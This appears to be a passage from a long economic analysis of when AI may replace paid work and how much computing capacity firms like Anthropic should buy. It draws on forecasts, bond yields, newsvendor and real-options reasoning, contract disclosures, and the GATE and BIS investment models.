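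The panel also forecast when the 80 percent horizon would reach eight hours, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Projecting from the May result, AI would reach eight hours by about October 2026 at the recent doubling time, and in early 2027 even with a seven-month doubling time. The experts' 2030 median is also hard to reconcile with their forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, which would imply eight hours by autumn 2027 if growth continued at the same rate.

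The forecast by Cotra, who works at METR, was closer but still too low. In January she forecast a 50 percent horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below 40 hours. By November, METR's estimate for the leading models was about 40 hours.

Other forecasters overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. The group then underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. In August 2026, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-times speedup in November.

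People can also draw the wrong economic conclusion from a correct forecast of AI's abilities. Patel recalls Amodei predicting three years earlier that a model would soon be hard to tell from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thinks this came true, but he had assumed that such a model could also automate large parts of white-collar work, and it could not.

The record is a reason to give less weight to slow forecasts of AI's measured abilities, at least for the next year or two. It is much less useful for predicting when AI will replace human work, because none of these checks covers how many paid hours AI has replaced.

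### Reading a date from interest rates

Investors also have money at stake in their views about AI. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that these views should show up in real interest rates, meaning rates adjusted for inflation. They first made the argument in January 2023 and later expanded it into a paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

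People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. If many people save less and borrow more, lenders can charge more. The standard formula is roughly:

> real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven spending × expected growth) + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later. The dislike of uneven spending is how strongly they want to spread spending evenly over time. The last term is there because people who expect to die soon also have little reason to save. Chow and colleagues conclude that investors who expected either very fast growth or a catastrophe from AI would demand high real rates.

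With impatience of 1 percent, a dislike of uneven spending of 1 and growth of 2 percent, the real rate is 3 percent. If growth jumps to 10 percent, the rate rises to 11. A long-term bond's yield is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over its life, so bonds of different lengths carry information about the date:

| Investors are sure that growth jumps to 10 percent | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
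|---|---|---|
| In 2 years | 9.4 percent | 10.5 percent |
| In 10 years | 3 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Never | 3 percent | 3 percent |

At the end of 2022 the real yield on 30-year US government bonds was about 1.6 percent. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish took this as evidence that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within the next 30 years. They also found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth, based on inflation-linked bonds and surveys of inflation expectations in many countries. Some earlier research had disputed this link.

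*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, 2025) later found similar evidence about investors' beliefs in US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard economic model, this means that investors lowered either their growth expectations or the probability they gave to extreme outcomes, including both extinction and abundance. But a release moves prices only to the extent that it surprises investors, so yields could have fallen because a model was less impressive than they had expected. The test also covers few releases, all of them before the much faster progress of 2026.

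Critics doubt that bond yields show when AI will replace human work. Investors may be wrong, and the few who expect such AI soon may have too little money to move the government bond market. Someone who bets correctly on higher rates may also have little use for the profit if AI brings extinction or abundance. Chow and colleagues answer that such an investor could take the profit as soon as other investors changed their minds, well before the AI arrived.

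Interest rates also respond to many other things. If investors gave a 10 percent chance to the two-year case in the table and otherwise expected no change, the 10-year yield would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points. During 2022, the real yield on 10-year American government bonds rose by more than two points as the Federal Reserve fought inflation. Heavy borrowing to build data centres can also push up rates, even if lenders have no view about when AI will replace human work.

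The formula also assumes that everyone shares in the growth. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs have good reason to save more now, which would lower interest rates. Replacement might therefore raise or lower rates, depending on who expects to gain.

AI could replace enough human work to pay for data centres without causing growth of 10 percent. In the economists' rapid scenario, annual growth is one percentage point higher than in their main forecast. In the formula above, that would raise real rates by one point, a rise that is easy to mistake for the effect of government borrowing or inflation policy. Low real rates are decent evidence that investors do not expect explosive growth soon, but weak evidence of when AI will do a fifth of knowledge work.

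Share prices respond more directly to AI revenue, but they depend on both its size and its timing. Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading, 19 November, at a price valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, AP reported. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year and a mature AI company is worth six times its annual revenue, that price is consistent with revenue of about $350 billion in 2028, $470 billion in 2031 or $760 billion in 2036. An investor who expects fast replacement and one who expects slow replacement could both consider the shares fairly priced.

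### When a model exists but nobody can buy it

Most forecasters who predict when AI will gain a capability assume that products with that capability will follow soon afterwards. That assumption weakened in late 2026. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. It also reported that both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that their staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use.

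An AI capability can therefore exist inside a laboratory before it reaches the market. The superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues describe could exist for months before any customer had access to it. The panel's definition of AGI, by contrast, requires a commercial product. Kinniment and colleagues evaluate public models, so their trend follows release dates and may understate what companies have already built.

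The date that matters to a data centre's owner is when a model goes on sale. A model that a company keeps for itself still uses chips and may help it develop the next model, but it doesn't replace any customer's staff. In the campus example where AI arrives after two years, a three-month delay lowers the NPV by a little over $2 billion, more than a third of the $6 billion gain.

How much a delay costs the whole industry depends on how many companies hold back. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, customers could still buy from Anthropic or Google, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so the date when AI replaces human work probably barely changed. A delay by all the leading companies, or a government-imposed pause, would postpone it for everyone. Mowshowitz considers such collective action possible, and Lifland and colleagues argue for it. Existing models would then have fewer new competitors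 and earn revenue for longer, offsetting some of the loss.

Partial restrictions cost much less. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone but limits Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved organisations, such as those in cybersecurity and biomedical research. Restrictions on hacking and biology remove little of what an accountant or a marketing department would pay for.

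An investor who uses the early forecasts has to adjust them for the chance that a developer withholds its AI. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance, the middle of the range given by Lifland and colleagues, that AI able to automate all white-collar work exists before 2028, and a 40 percent chance that its developer then withholds it for at least a year. The chance that customers can buy it before 2028 is at most 30 percent. Those customers would still have to reorganise their work before they paid for fewer hours of labour.

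## How much computing capacity to buy when the date is unknown

A company has to decide how much computing capacity to buy before it knows when AI will replace paid work. The lead time between ordering capacity and being able to use it is one to two years. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because its chief executive explained his reasoning in public and the company's share prospectus later showed the contracts it had signed.

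### Amodei's argument for buying less

In the February interview with Patel, Amodei considered what to order if revenue kept growing tenfold a year and reached $1 trillion at the end of 2027. To serve that demand, Anthropic could order $1 trillion of computing a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. But if revenue came in at only $800 billion, he said, no "hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. He expected the same result if the growth came a year late or was fivefold a year instead of tenfold. He therefore orders enough for revenue in the hundreds of billions and accepts that Anthropic may have to turn customers away.

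The $800 billion example is exaggerated, because it assumes that the company spends every dollar it expects to earn on computing. Anthropic spent 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that ratio, a buyer expecting $1 trillion would order $580 billion a year:

| What happens by the end of 2027 | Yearly revenue, $ billion | Left after computing, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold growth, as planned | 1,000 | 420 |
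| A fifth less than planned | 800 | 220 |
| Fivefold growth | 250 | -330 |
| Tenfold growth, a year late | 100 | -480 |

Amodei's other two examples are sound. No company of Anthropic's size could finance a loss of more than $300 billion in one year with more payments due in later years.

### Patel's challenge

Patel thought this caution suited someone with moderate expectations, but not someone who expects a "country of geniuses in a data center" within three years. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing to run such a country. If banks and drug companies were slow to employ the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on AI research. Patel argued that Amodei's own dates implied he should want $10 trillion of computing by 2029 at the latest.

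Amodei replied that nobody could produce that much for mid-2027, and that a company that ordered it would go bankrupt if the AI arrived in mid-2028 instead. He also argued that the industry as a whole was already close to what Patel described. It was building perhaps 10-15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly tripling that amount each year, which would give about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10-15 billion a year per gigawatt, that is $3-4.5 trillion of computing a year.

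This last part of the reply is weak. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, building 300 gigawatts in one year would cost about $12 trillion, eight times what TrendForce expects the nine largest buyers to spend in 2027. The tripling would have to stop before reaching that scale. An industry total also isn't enough to determine how much one company should order.

The argument about timing is much stronger, because the earnings may come late even if the AI arrives on schedule. Amodei gave the example of medicine, where a cure has to go through trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone. Patel's best answer is that AI doing AI research needs no customers. But research alone doesn't bring in the money to pay for computing, and Amodei expects diminishing returns from spending more on it.

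Patel ended up agreeing that Anthropic's purchases made sense, but for a different reason. He thought such AI was still a long way off. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the size of a company's orders when it expects such AI to arrive.

### The newsvendor rule

Operations researchers call this type of decision the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who has to order tomorrow's papers without knowing how many people will want one. The seller should keep adding papers until the expected profit from one more equals the expected waste. That happens when:

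> chance that demand does not exceed the order = cost of shortage ÷ (cost of shortage + cost of excess)

The cost of shortage is the profit missed by having one unit too few, and the cost of excess is the money wasted by having one too many.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. Suppose a dollar of capacity brings in two dollars in the year it is used. A buyer who is one dollar short then misses one dollar of profit. If surplus capacity can be dropped after a year, each surplus dollar costs one dollar, and the ratio of missed profit to missed profit plus surplus cost is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 1/2. If the buyer has to pay for the surplus through five idle years, the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or 1/6.

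At 1/2, the buyer orders enough to meet its median forecast and is as likely to have too much as too little. At 1/6, it orders so little that demand will exceed the order five times out of six, so a shortage doesn't mean it made a mistake.

The table shows how far apart these answers are when the buyer's median forecast is a need for $100 billion of capacity a year. The forecast is lognormal, with about a two-in-three chance that the true need is between $50 billion and $200 billion.

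| Years that surplus capacity stands idle | Ratio | Capacity to order, $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 100 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 74 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 63 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 51 |

The rule also shows why Amodei can believe his own forecast and still order cautiously. At a ratio of 1/6, the last unit of capacity is worth buying only if the chance of needing it is at least five in six, and he gives only about even odds that his "country of geniuses" will arrive within three years.

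However, five idle years is a pessimistic assumption for a fast-growing company. If Anthropic ordered enough capacity for $1 trillion in revenue and earned only $250 billion, but revenue kept growing fivefold a year, the surplus would stand idle for about a year and the ratio would be closer to 1/2. A ratio of 1/6 suits a buyer who fears that growth will stop, perhaps because replacement is ten years away.

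The formula ignores bankruptcy. It treats a loss of $400 billion as 400 times as bad as a loss of $1 billion, even though the larger loss would end the company. A buyer in Anthropic's position also needs to limit its purchases to what it could still pay for if things went badly. Amodei described such a limit at a conference in December 2025, saying Anthropic wanted to be confident "even in the 10th percentile scenario", according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. In that scenario, revenue is so low that only one outcome in ten is worse.

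He added that profit margins determine the size of the company's buffer. In the example above, the tenth-percentile need is $41 billion of capacity, which would bring in $82 billion of revenue. If other costs take a third of that revenue, about the same share as at Anthropic in the third quarter, the company can safely owe $55 billion for computing. This is close to the 1/6 answer and about half the median forecast. A company with lower other costs could order more at the same risk.

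Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, contrasts Amodei's position with the spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. These three companies have profits from other businesses, and Amazon and Alphabet can rent surplus chips to other customers. They would therefore lose less by buying too much capacity, so with the same forecast they should order more than Anthropic does.

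### The value of waiting

Unlike the newsvendor, who has to order today, a company that can put off part of its order may learn something about the date in the meantime. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) that when an investment cannot be undone and its payoff is uncertain, a positive NPV is usually not enough to justify it, because investing now gives up the chance to decide later with better information.

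Suppose a campus costs $40 billion, and the buyer will know in a year whether AI is about to replace work on a large scale. If it is, the campus will be worth $60 billion on opening day. If not, it will be worth $30 billion. The two outcomes are equally likely, so a campus bought now is worth $45 billion on average and has a net present value of $5 billion. A buyer who waits a year will build only if the campus will be worth $60 billion, which gives a 50 percent chance of gaining $20 billion. Discounted at 10 percent, that chance is worth $9.1 billion today, so waiting is better even though buying now would be profitable on average.

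For an investment that a firm can put off indefinitely, the general rule is:

> invest when value of project ≥ cost × β ÷ (β - 1)

Here β is the number above 1 that solves ½σ²β(β - 1) + μβ = r, where r is the discount rate, μ the expected yearly growth in the project's value and σ the yearly volatility of that value. Higher volatility brings β closer to 1, which raises the hurdle. With a discount rate of 10 percent and growth of 2.5 percent, a project has to be worth 1.9 times its cost if volatility is 20 percent, 2.9 times at 40 percent and 4.4 times at 60 percent.

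These multiples are too high for AI chips. The formula assumes that the project earns money forever and that waiting loses only the earnings in between. But a chip has a five-year life, and when rivals are also buying, waiting loses more than those earnings.

### Queues, prices and lost customers

In the example, waiting a year is no longer worthwhile if the price of the campus rises more than 22 percent, from $40 billion to above $49 billion. Such a rise was quite possible in 2026, when H100 rents went up 22 percent in a single month. The advantage of waiting also disappears if customers go elsewhere during the delay and the value of the campus in the good case falls from $60 billion to below $51 billion.

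Shortages make both more likely. In November, Nick Patience of the analyst firm Futurum noted that Microsoft and Amazon say they cannot add capacity fast enough, and that his firm expects memory demand to exceed supply into 2028. Grid connections take five to seven years in many regions, so a company that waits for certainty may be unable to buy capacity at any reasonable price.

Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* notes that an AI developer short of computing capacity can limit use, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive capacity elsewhere. Customers affected by limits or delays may choose a competitor, and some will not come back. If each dollar of missing capacity costs the buyer five years of a customer's profit, the ratio in the newsvendor rule rises from 1/6 to 5 ÷ (5 + 5), or 1/2, and the buyer should again order for its median forecast.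 Competition can even push buyers to build more than the market needs.

The suppliers may also be competitors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (reported in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The three companies could also learn about Anthropic's plans from its orders.

### Buying in stages

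A buyer can keep most of the benefit of waiting, without losing its place in the queue, by first buying what takes longest to get and delaying the purchase of what loses value fastest. In a one-gigawatt campus, power supply costs about $2 billion and computing equipment costs $28 billion. In the example, the buyer could spend $2 billion now on a site and a grid connection, and the other $38 billion in a year if the news is good.

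| Plan | Good case | Bad case | Value today, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy everything now | Gain 20 | Lose 10 | 5.0 |
| Wait a year, if power is still available | Gain 20, a year later | Nothing | 9.1 |
| Secure power now, decide on the rest in a year | Gain 22 a year later, less 2 now | Lose 2 | 8.0 |
| Wait a year, then find no power | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |

Securing power costs the buyer about $1 billion more than waiting for free, and protects it from losing the project. Even in the bad case, the $2 billion may not be wasted, because another user might take over the connection.

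Anthropic has begun to buy capacity in two steps through a programme called Anthropic Direct. It secures data-centre capacity early and puts off committing to chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to *Anthropic, Amended*, a close reading of the revised prospectus by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). Partner companies secure the land, power and buildings and run the sites, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Forlini reports that lease payments under the programme come to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, so Anthropic has already committed to equipment for part of the capacity.

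Cancellation rights are another way to limit the cost of excess capacity. According to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, on Nvidia chips into 2029. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity. Either company can cancel one of the two agreements on 90 days' notice after January 2027, and the other after March 2027. Anthropic could therefore be out of both by the end of May 2027, having paid at most about $16 billion that year.

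In the newsvendor model, a three-month exit right cuts the cost of excess capacity from five dollars to 25 cents, which raises the critical ratio from 1/6 to 4/5. A buyer with that right should order well above its median forecast.

The right to cancel is worth less than that, because SpaceXAI has it too. SpaceXAI would have the most reason to cancel when computing is scarce and it can charge someone else more, which is also when Anthropic would have the most trouble finding a replacement. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3-5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors says the notice periods open months before Anthropic expects to have much of its long-term replacement capacity.

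### Why customers may also wait

The firms that would use AI to replace work have a similar choice, and their decisions determine when the sellers' revenue arrives. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully now, run a small pilot, or wait a year. Full deployment earns money at once but has a large set-up cost that the firm cannot recover. A pilot earns nothing at first but teaches the firm how to use AI, so a later deployment is worth more. If the firm runs a pilot or waits, it sees next year's AI before it decides.

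The result depends mostly on how much a system installed today benefits from better models later:

> AI level of the installed system next year = today's level + ρ × (next year's level - today's level)

If ρ is 1, the firm can simply swap in the new model, but if ρ is 0, it has to pay the set-up cost again to gain anything. The table gives the value of each choice in arbitrary units, using Tewari's invented figures.

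| Expected AI level next year (today = 1) | ρ | Deploy now | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | -0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

In the rows where ρ is 0.2, expecting faster progress makes deploying now slightly more valuable and a pilot far more valuable. Expecting better AI can therefore make it rational to put off full deployment, which Tewari calls the AI waiting paradox. Greater uncertainty about next year's AI also raises the value of piloting and waiting, since the firm can decline to deploy if AI disappoints, but it doesn't raise the value of deploying now.

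A company buying chips could see models improve quickly while revenue from replaced work stays small, because customers are running pilots and waiting for the next model. This effect should be weakest for software that makes it easy to switch models.

Tewari's model has only two periods and leaves out competition between firms, although competition would make waiting more expensive. It also assumes flexibility is free, when adaptable systems can cost more to build. Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI and may hold investments that the subject affects. The argument still matches the Census supplement, in which most firms reported using AI in only a few functions.

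### What Anthropic has signed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, was the company's first public account of its computing contracts. It left the total blank, so readers added up different items. Forlini counted up to $567 billion, Kahn up to $750 billion and Mowshowitz roughly $800 billion. Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised it to $900.9 billion on 10 November. Almost all of it is for computing and infrastructure.

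Anthropic's compute payments are spread over almost two decades, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest due from 2031 to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The total excludes a further $150-175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

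Some of the main agreements are much harder to leave than others:

| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google, to July 2033 | At least 121.3 | Minimum payment whatever Anthropic uses |
| Amazon, to April 2036 | At least 110.0 | Same |
| Microsoft, to May 2033 | At least 44.9 | Same, but Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI, into 2029 | Up to 120.5 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

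Zinner notes that Anthropic can end any of the first three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Together the three total $276.2 billion. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, the money is due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a late data centre also delays the bill.

Cape Fear Advisors reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total depended on conditions or could be terminated by Anthropic or a supplier. Some suppliers, for example, still have to raise the money to build. Anthropic warns that such capacity may be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". These terms protect Anthropic from paying for data centres that never open, but they could also leave it short of computing capacity it had planned to use.

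Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn. In June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic is trying to persuade large customers to sign fixed multi-year contracts in return for lower prices, which would pass some of the risk to them.

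The company writes that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments, but it expects growth to slow and warns that it may have to cut prices.

### What running short cost, and how long the cash would last

Anthropic ran short of computing capacity in 2026 because it had bought cautiously. In December 2025, Amodei did not know whether annualised revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the next year. By October 2026 it had reached $80 billion. To serve the extra demand, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term capacity, which it says costs significantly more than its long contracts.

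Anthropic's spending on computing rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. At the earlier ratio, the third-quarter bill would have been about $1.7 billion lower. If all of that difference was the extra cost of short-term capacity, Anthropic paid about 50 percent more for that capacity than it would have under long contracts. This estimate is rough because efficiency gains and changes in research spending also affect the ratio.

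Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. But $2.0 billion of its costs was a non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme, without which it would have made about $1.4 billion. Running short of compute reduced Anthropic's profit margin but did not threaten its survival.

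With a 50 percent premium, a shortage costs 50 cents per dollar of capacity instead of a dollar. If the capacity would otherwise sit idle for five years, the newsvendor ratio is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 5), or 1/11, which supports even more caution than 1/6. The conclusion reverses if there is no capacity to rent. Kahn reports that serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, so each dollar spent on that computing brought in nearly seven dollars. If Anthropic had to turn away customers that profitable, the ratio would be slightly above 1/2.

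An AI developer that is short of computing can first take it from research. Amodei told Patel that research gets less computing when demand is higher than expected and gets the surplus when demand is lower. This reduces the short-run loss from buying too much or too little, but a company that keeps taking computing from research will eventually have worse models to sell.

The figures in the prospectus also allow a rough test of the opposite mistake, buying too much. After the first twelve months, the commitments average about $117 billion a year until the end of 2030. At two dollars of revenue per dollar of computing, Anthropic would need about $235 billion a year to cover them comfortably, almost three times its October revenue rate. If all of that revenue came from replacing jobs that cost $100,000 a year each, and Anthropic received 20 percent of that cost, AI would be doing the work of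 about 12 million people for Anthropic's customers alone.

Suppose instead that growth stops. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the share sale. Its non-computing costs ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding the donation charge.

| Yearly revenue from October 2026 | Cash runs out |
|---|---|
| Stays at $80 billion | Autumn 2029 |
| Falls to $40 billion | Summer 2028 |

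Anthropic could therefore survive a delay of two or three years in the growth it is counting on, but not a ten-year delay without many more customers like those it already has. Its money would probably last longer than estimated here, because payments are likely to start below the average and rise, the share sale brought in more cash, and Anthropic could cancel some agreements and cut other costs.

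Some of Anthropic's reserve funding would be hardest to get when the company most needed it. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but Zinner notes that the money depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, and Google can defer it if Anthropic misses them. Amazon's further $15 billion depends on computing milestones instead, so a revenue shortfall would not by itself block it.

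## Whether the industry as a whole is building too much or too little

A single buyer can use the newsvendor rule to decide how much capacity to order. The rule treats the arrival date as fixed, which is reasonable for one company. But all the companies' orders together may change the date, because developers use computing to build better AI. They also change what each order is worth, because the companies compete for the same customers. Epoch AI modelled the first effect and found that the world invests far too little in AI. In a model from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, the focus is on competition, and the industry builds about one and a half times as much as it should.

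### How spending could bring the date forward

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a simulation of the world economy that calculates the pace of automation instead of taking it from a forecast. The calculation runs in a loop:

1. Part of the world's output goes into chips, chip factories, data centres and research on hardware and algorithms.
2. This spending raises effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
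3. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more work on each, as if firms had hired extra "digital workers".
4. Output rises, and part of the increase goes back into step 1.

Expanding quickly costs extra in the model because suppliers can grow only so fast. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. The four largest buyers' capital spending that year was $416 billion, about a sixtieth as much. Half of the $25 trillion, spent on campuses at $41 billion a gigawatt, would pay for about 300 gigawatts in a single year. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts by 2032.

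The sum is so large because the world pays about $50 trillion a year in wages, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that. Getting such AI a year sooner would add one more year of that gain, which the table discounts at 10 percent from the original arrival date. This simplified illustration assumes that AI takes over all paid work at once.

| Who counts the gain | Yearly gain, $ trillion | Two years becomes one, $ trillion | Ten years becomes nine, $ trillion |
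|---|---|---|---|
| A planner, counting everything | 50 | 41 | 19 |
| All AI sellers, keeping 20 percent | 10 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| One of four equal sellers | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A planner would pay up to $19 trillion now to shorten a ten-year wait to nine years, while one of four sellers would pay about $1 trillion. Wages also overstate the gain to society, because a replaced worker who finds no other job loses what the customer saves. GATE's default scenario avoids this problem by assuming that displaced workers move smoothly to tasks that AI cannot yet do.

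### How strongly human work holds back growth

With the same default settings, the world economy may grow by more than 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. The simulation gives 23 percent growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. That also weakens the investment result, because the expected growth justifies investing the $25 trillion.

Growth depends heavily on how well plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work. GATE combines tasks with the same type of formula used earlier for programming, where Demirer and colleagues' estimate gave an exponent of -3. GATE's default exponent is -0.65, which makes the bottleneck much weaker. The next table uses a simplified formula without capital to show the most that output could rise if AI did unlimited work in 30 percent of tasks.

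| What displaced workers do | Exponent -0.65, as in GATE | Exponent -3, as in programming |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the remaining tasks | 147 percent | 61 percent |
| Stop working | 73 percent | 13 percent |

In the worst case, a 13 percent rise spread over ten years would add little more than one percentage point a year to growth. Programming may be a poor guide to the whole economy, and Potlogea and Ho say that much tighter bottlenecks usually do not prevent very fast growth in GATE. Still, the choice between these exponents matters a great deal, and there is little evidence for either.

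### What the add-ons change

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the results less extreme with three optional settings. An "R&D wedge" makes developers ignore much of the benefit that their research brings to others. With investor uncertainty, investors see even odds that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks. Labour frictions prevent displaced workers from switching to other tasks.

The wedge alone barely changes the best level of investment for 2025. Adding investor uncertainty lowers it from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, or roughly $16 trillion, which is still nearly 40 times what the four largest buyers spent. With all three settings on, the economy grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak in the twentieth century.

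The wedge probably has so little effect because it applies only to research. The planner still counts the full benefit of every chip, including whatever customers would keep. A capture share of 20 percent would be a much broader discount, but GATE does not include one because it leaves out market power and competition between sellers.

### What GATE leaves out

For the owner of a data centre, GATE's most serious omission is diffusion, the years firms can take to get approvals, retrain staff and reorganise. In the model, output rises once AI can do a task and there is enough computing to run it.

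If customers need five years to adopt AI, the gains arrive five years later and, at a 10 percent discount rate, are worth 38 percent less today. That alone would still leave the best level of investment far above actual spending. The delay does more harm to the loop in which extra output pays for the next round of investment, because there is little extra output during those five years. Chips bought to serve customers would also wear out at about the time the customers arrived. Slow diffusion should therefore shift the best plan away from capacity for customers and towards research. This is an inference from the model's structure, and a simulation might give a different balance.

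GATE also leaves out the robots that AI would need for manual work, any shortage of training data, and new tasks that people might take up as AI does the old ones. Some AI researchers, by contrast, consider it too cautious because it does not allow AI to improve itself rapidly without more chips and a much larger economy.

Potlogea and Ho say they cannot fully explain why actual investment is so much lower than GATE's figure. They suggest that investors may fear regulation or taxes on AI profits, or may see a flaw in the model. They treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little, and advise moderate confidence.

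The reviewer who assessed the paper for Epoch AI recommended publishing it but objected that the relation between human and AI work never changes in the model. AI that now does routine work for experts may later supervise or replace them. The reviewer also doubted that the world necessarily spends too little on AI research, since developers ignore both the risks and the benefits their work creates for others. In a market where the winner takes nearly everything, firms may overinvest early to strengthen their claim on later monopoly profits. GATE has one planner and no rivals, so it cannot capture this effect.

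### How a race leads to overbuilding

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, models firms competing for a few dominant positions, with the winners taking most of the revenue. It builds on older research on contests and cites a study of lobbying with several winners.

In a simple example with invented numbers, four firms compete for a market worth $1,000 billion, and each firm's share of the revenue equals its share of total spending.

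| What happens | One firm's spending, $ billion | Its share of revenue | Its profit, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four spend the same | 188 | 25 percent | 63 |
| It halves its spending and the others do not | 94 | 14 percent | 49 |
| It spends half as much again and the others do not | 281 | 33 percent | 52 |
| All four halve their spending | 94 | 25 percent | 156 |

No firm gains by changing its plan alone, but all of them would earn far more if they cut back together. Half of the spending serves only to defend each firm's share.

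Extra capacity in real data centres is at least partly useful, because it lowers prices and brings in more customers. How much revenue it adds depends on how strongly demand responds to lower prices. If the industry adds 10 percent more capacity and prices fall by 5 percent, total revenue rises by about 4.5 percent. If prices fall by 9 percent, total revenue stays about the same, and one firm can gain revenue only if its rivals lose it. This probably explains why the BIS model gives more overbuilding when demand is less elastic, that is, when lower prices attract fewer extra purchases.

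In Rungcharoenkitkul's conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, and the ratio rises to around three when demand is less elastic. The four largest buyers have guided to $720-740 billion of capital spending for 2026. Using these ratios, the efficient amount would be about $490 billion in the baseline and $240 billion with less elastic demand. The first figure is still above last year's spending, while the second is roughly the 2024 level. These estimates are rough because the ratios describe the boom as a whole and some of the capital spending is unrelated to AI.

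### What the BIS estimate depends on

Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and the terms of disclosed deals. BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), which uses a version of the model, also mentions evidence from earlier technology booms. How much customers will eventually spend is the most important number for judging overbuilding, but it remains an assumption because accounts and deals show only how much firms have committed and how they are paying for it.

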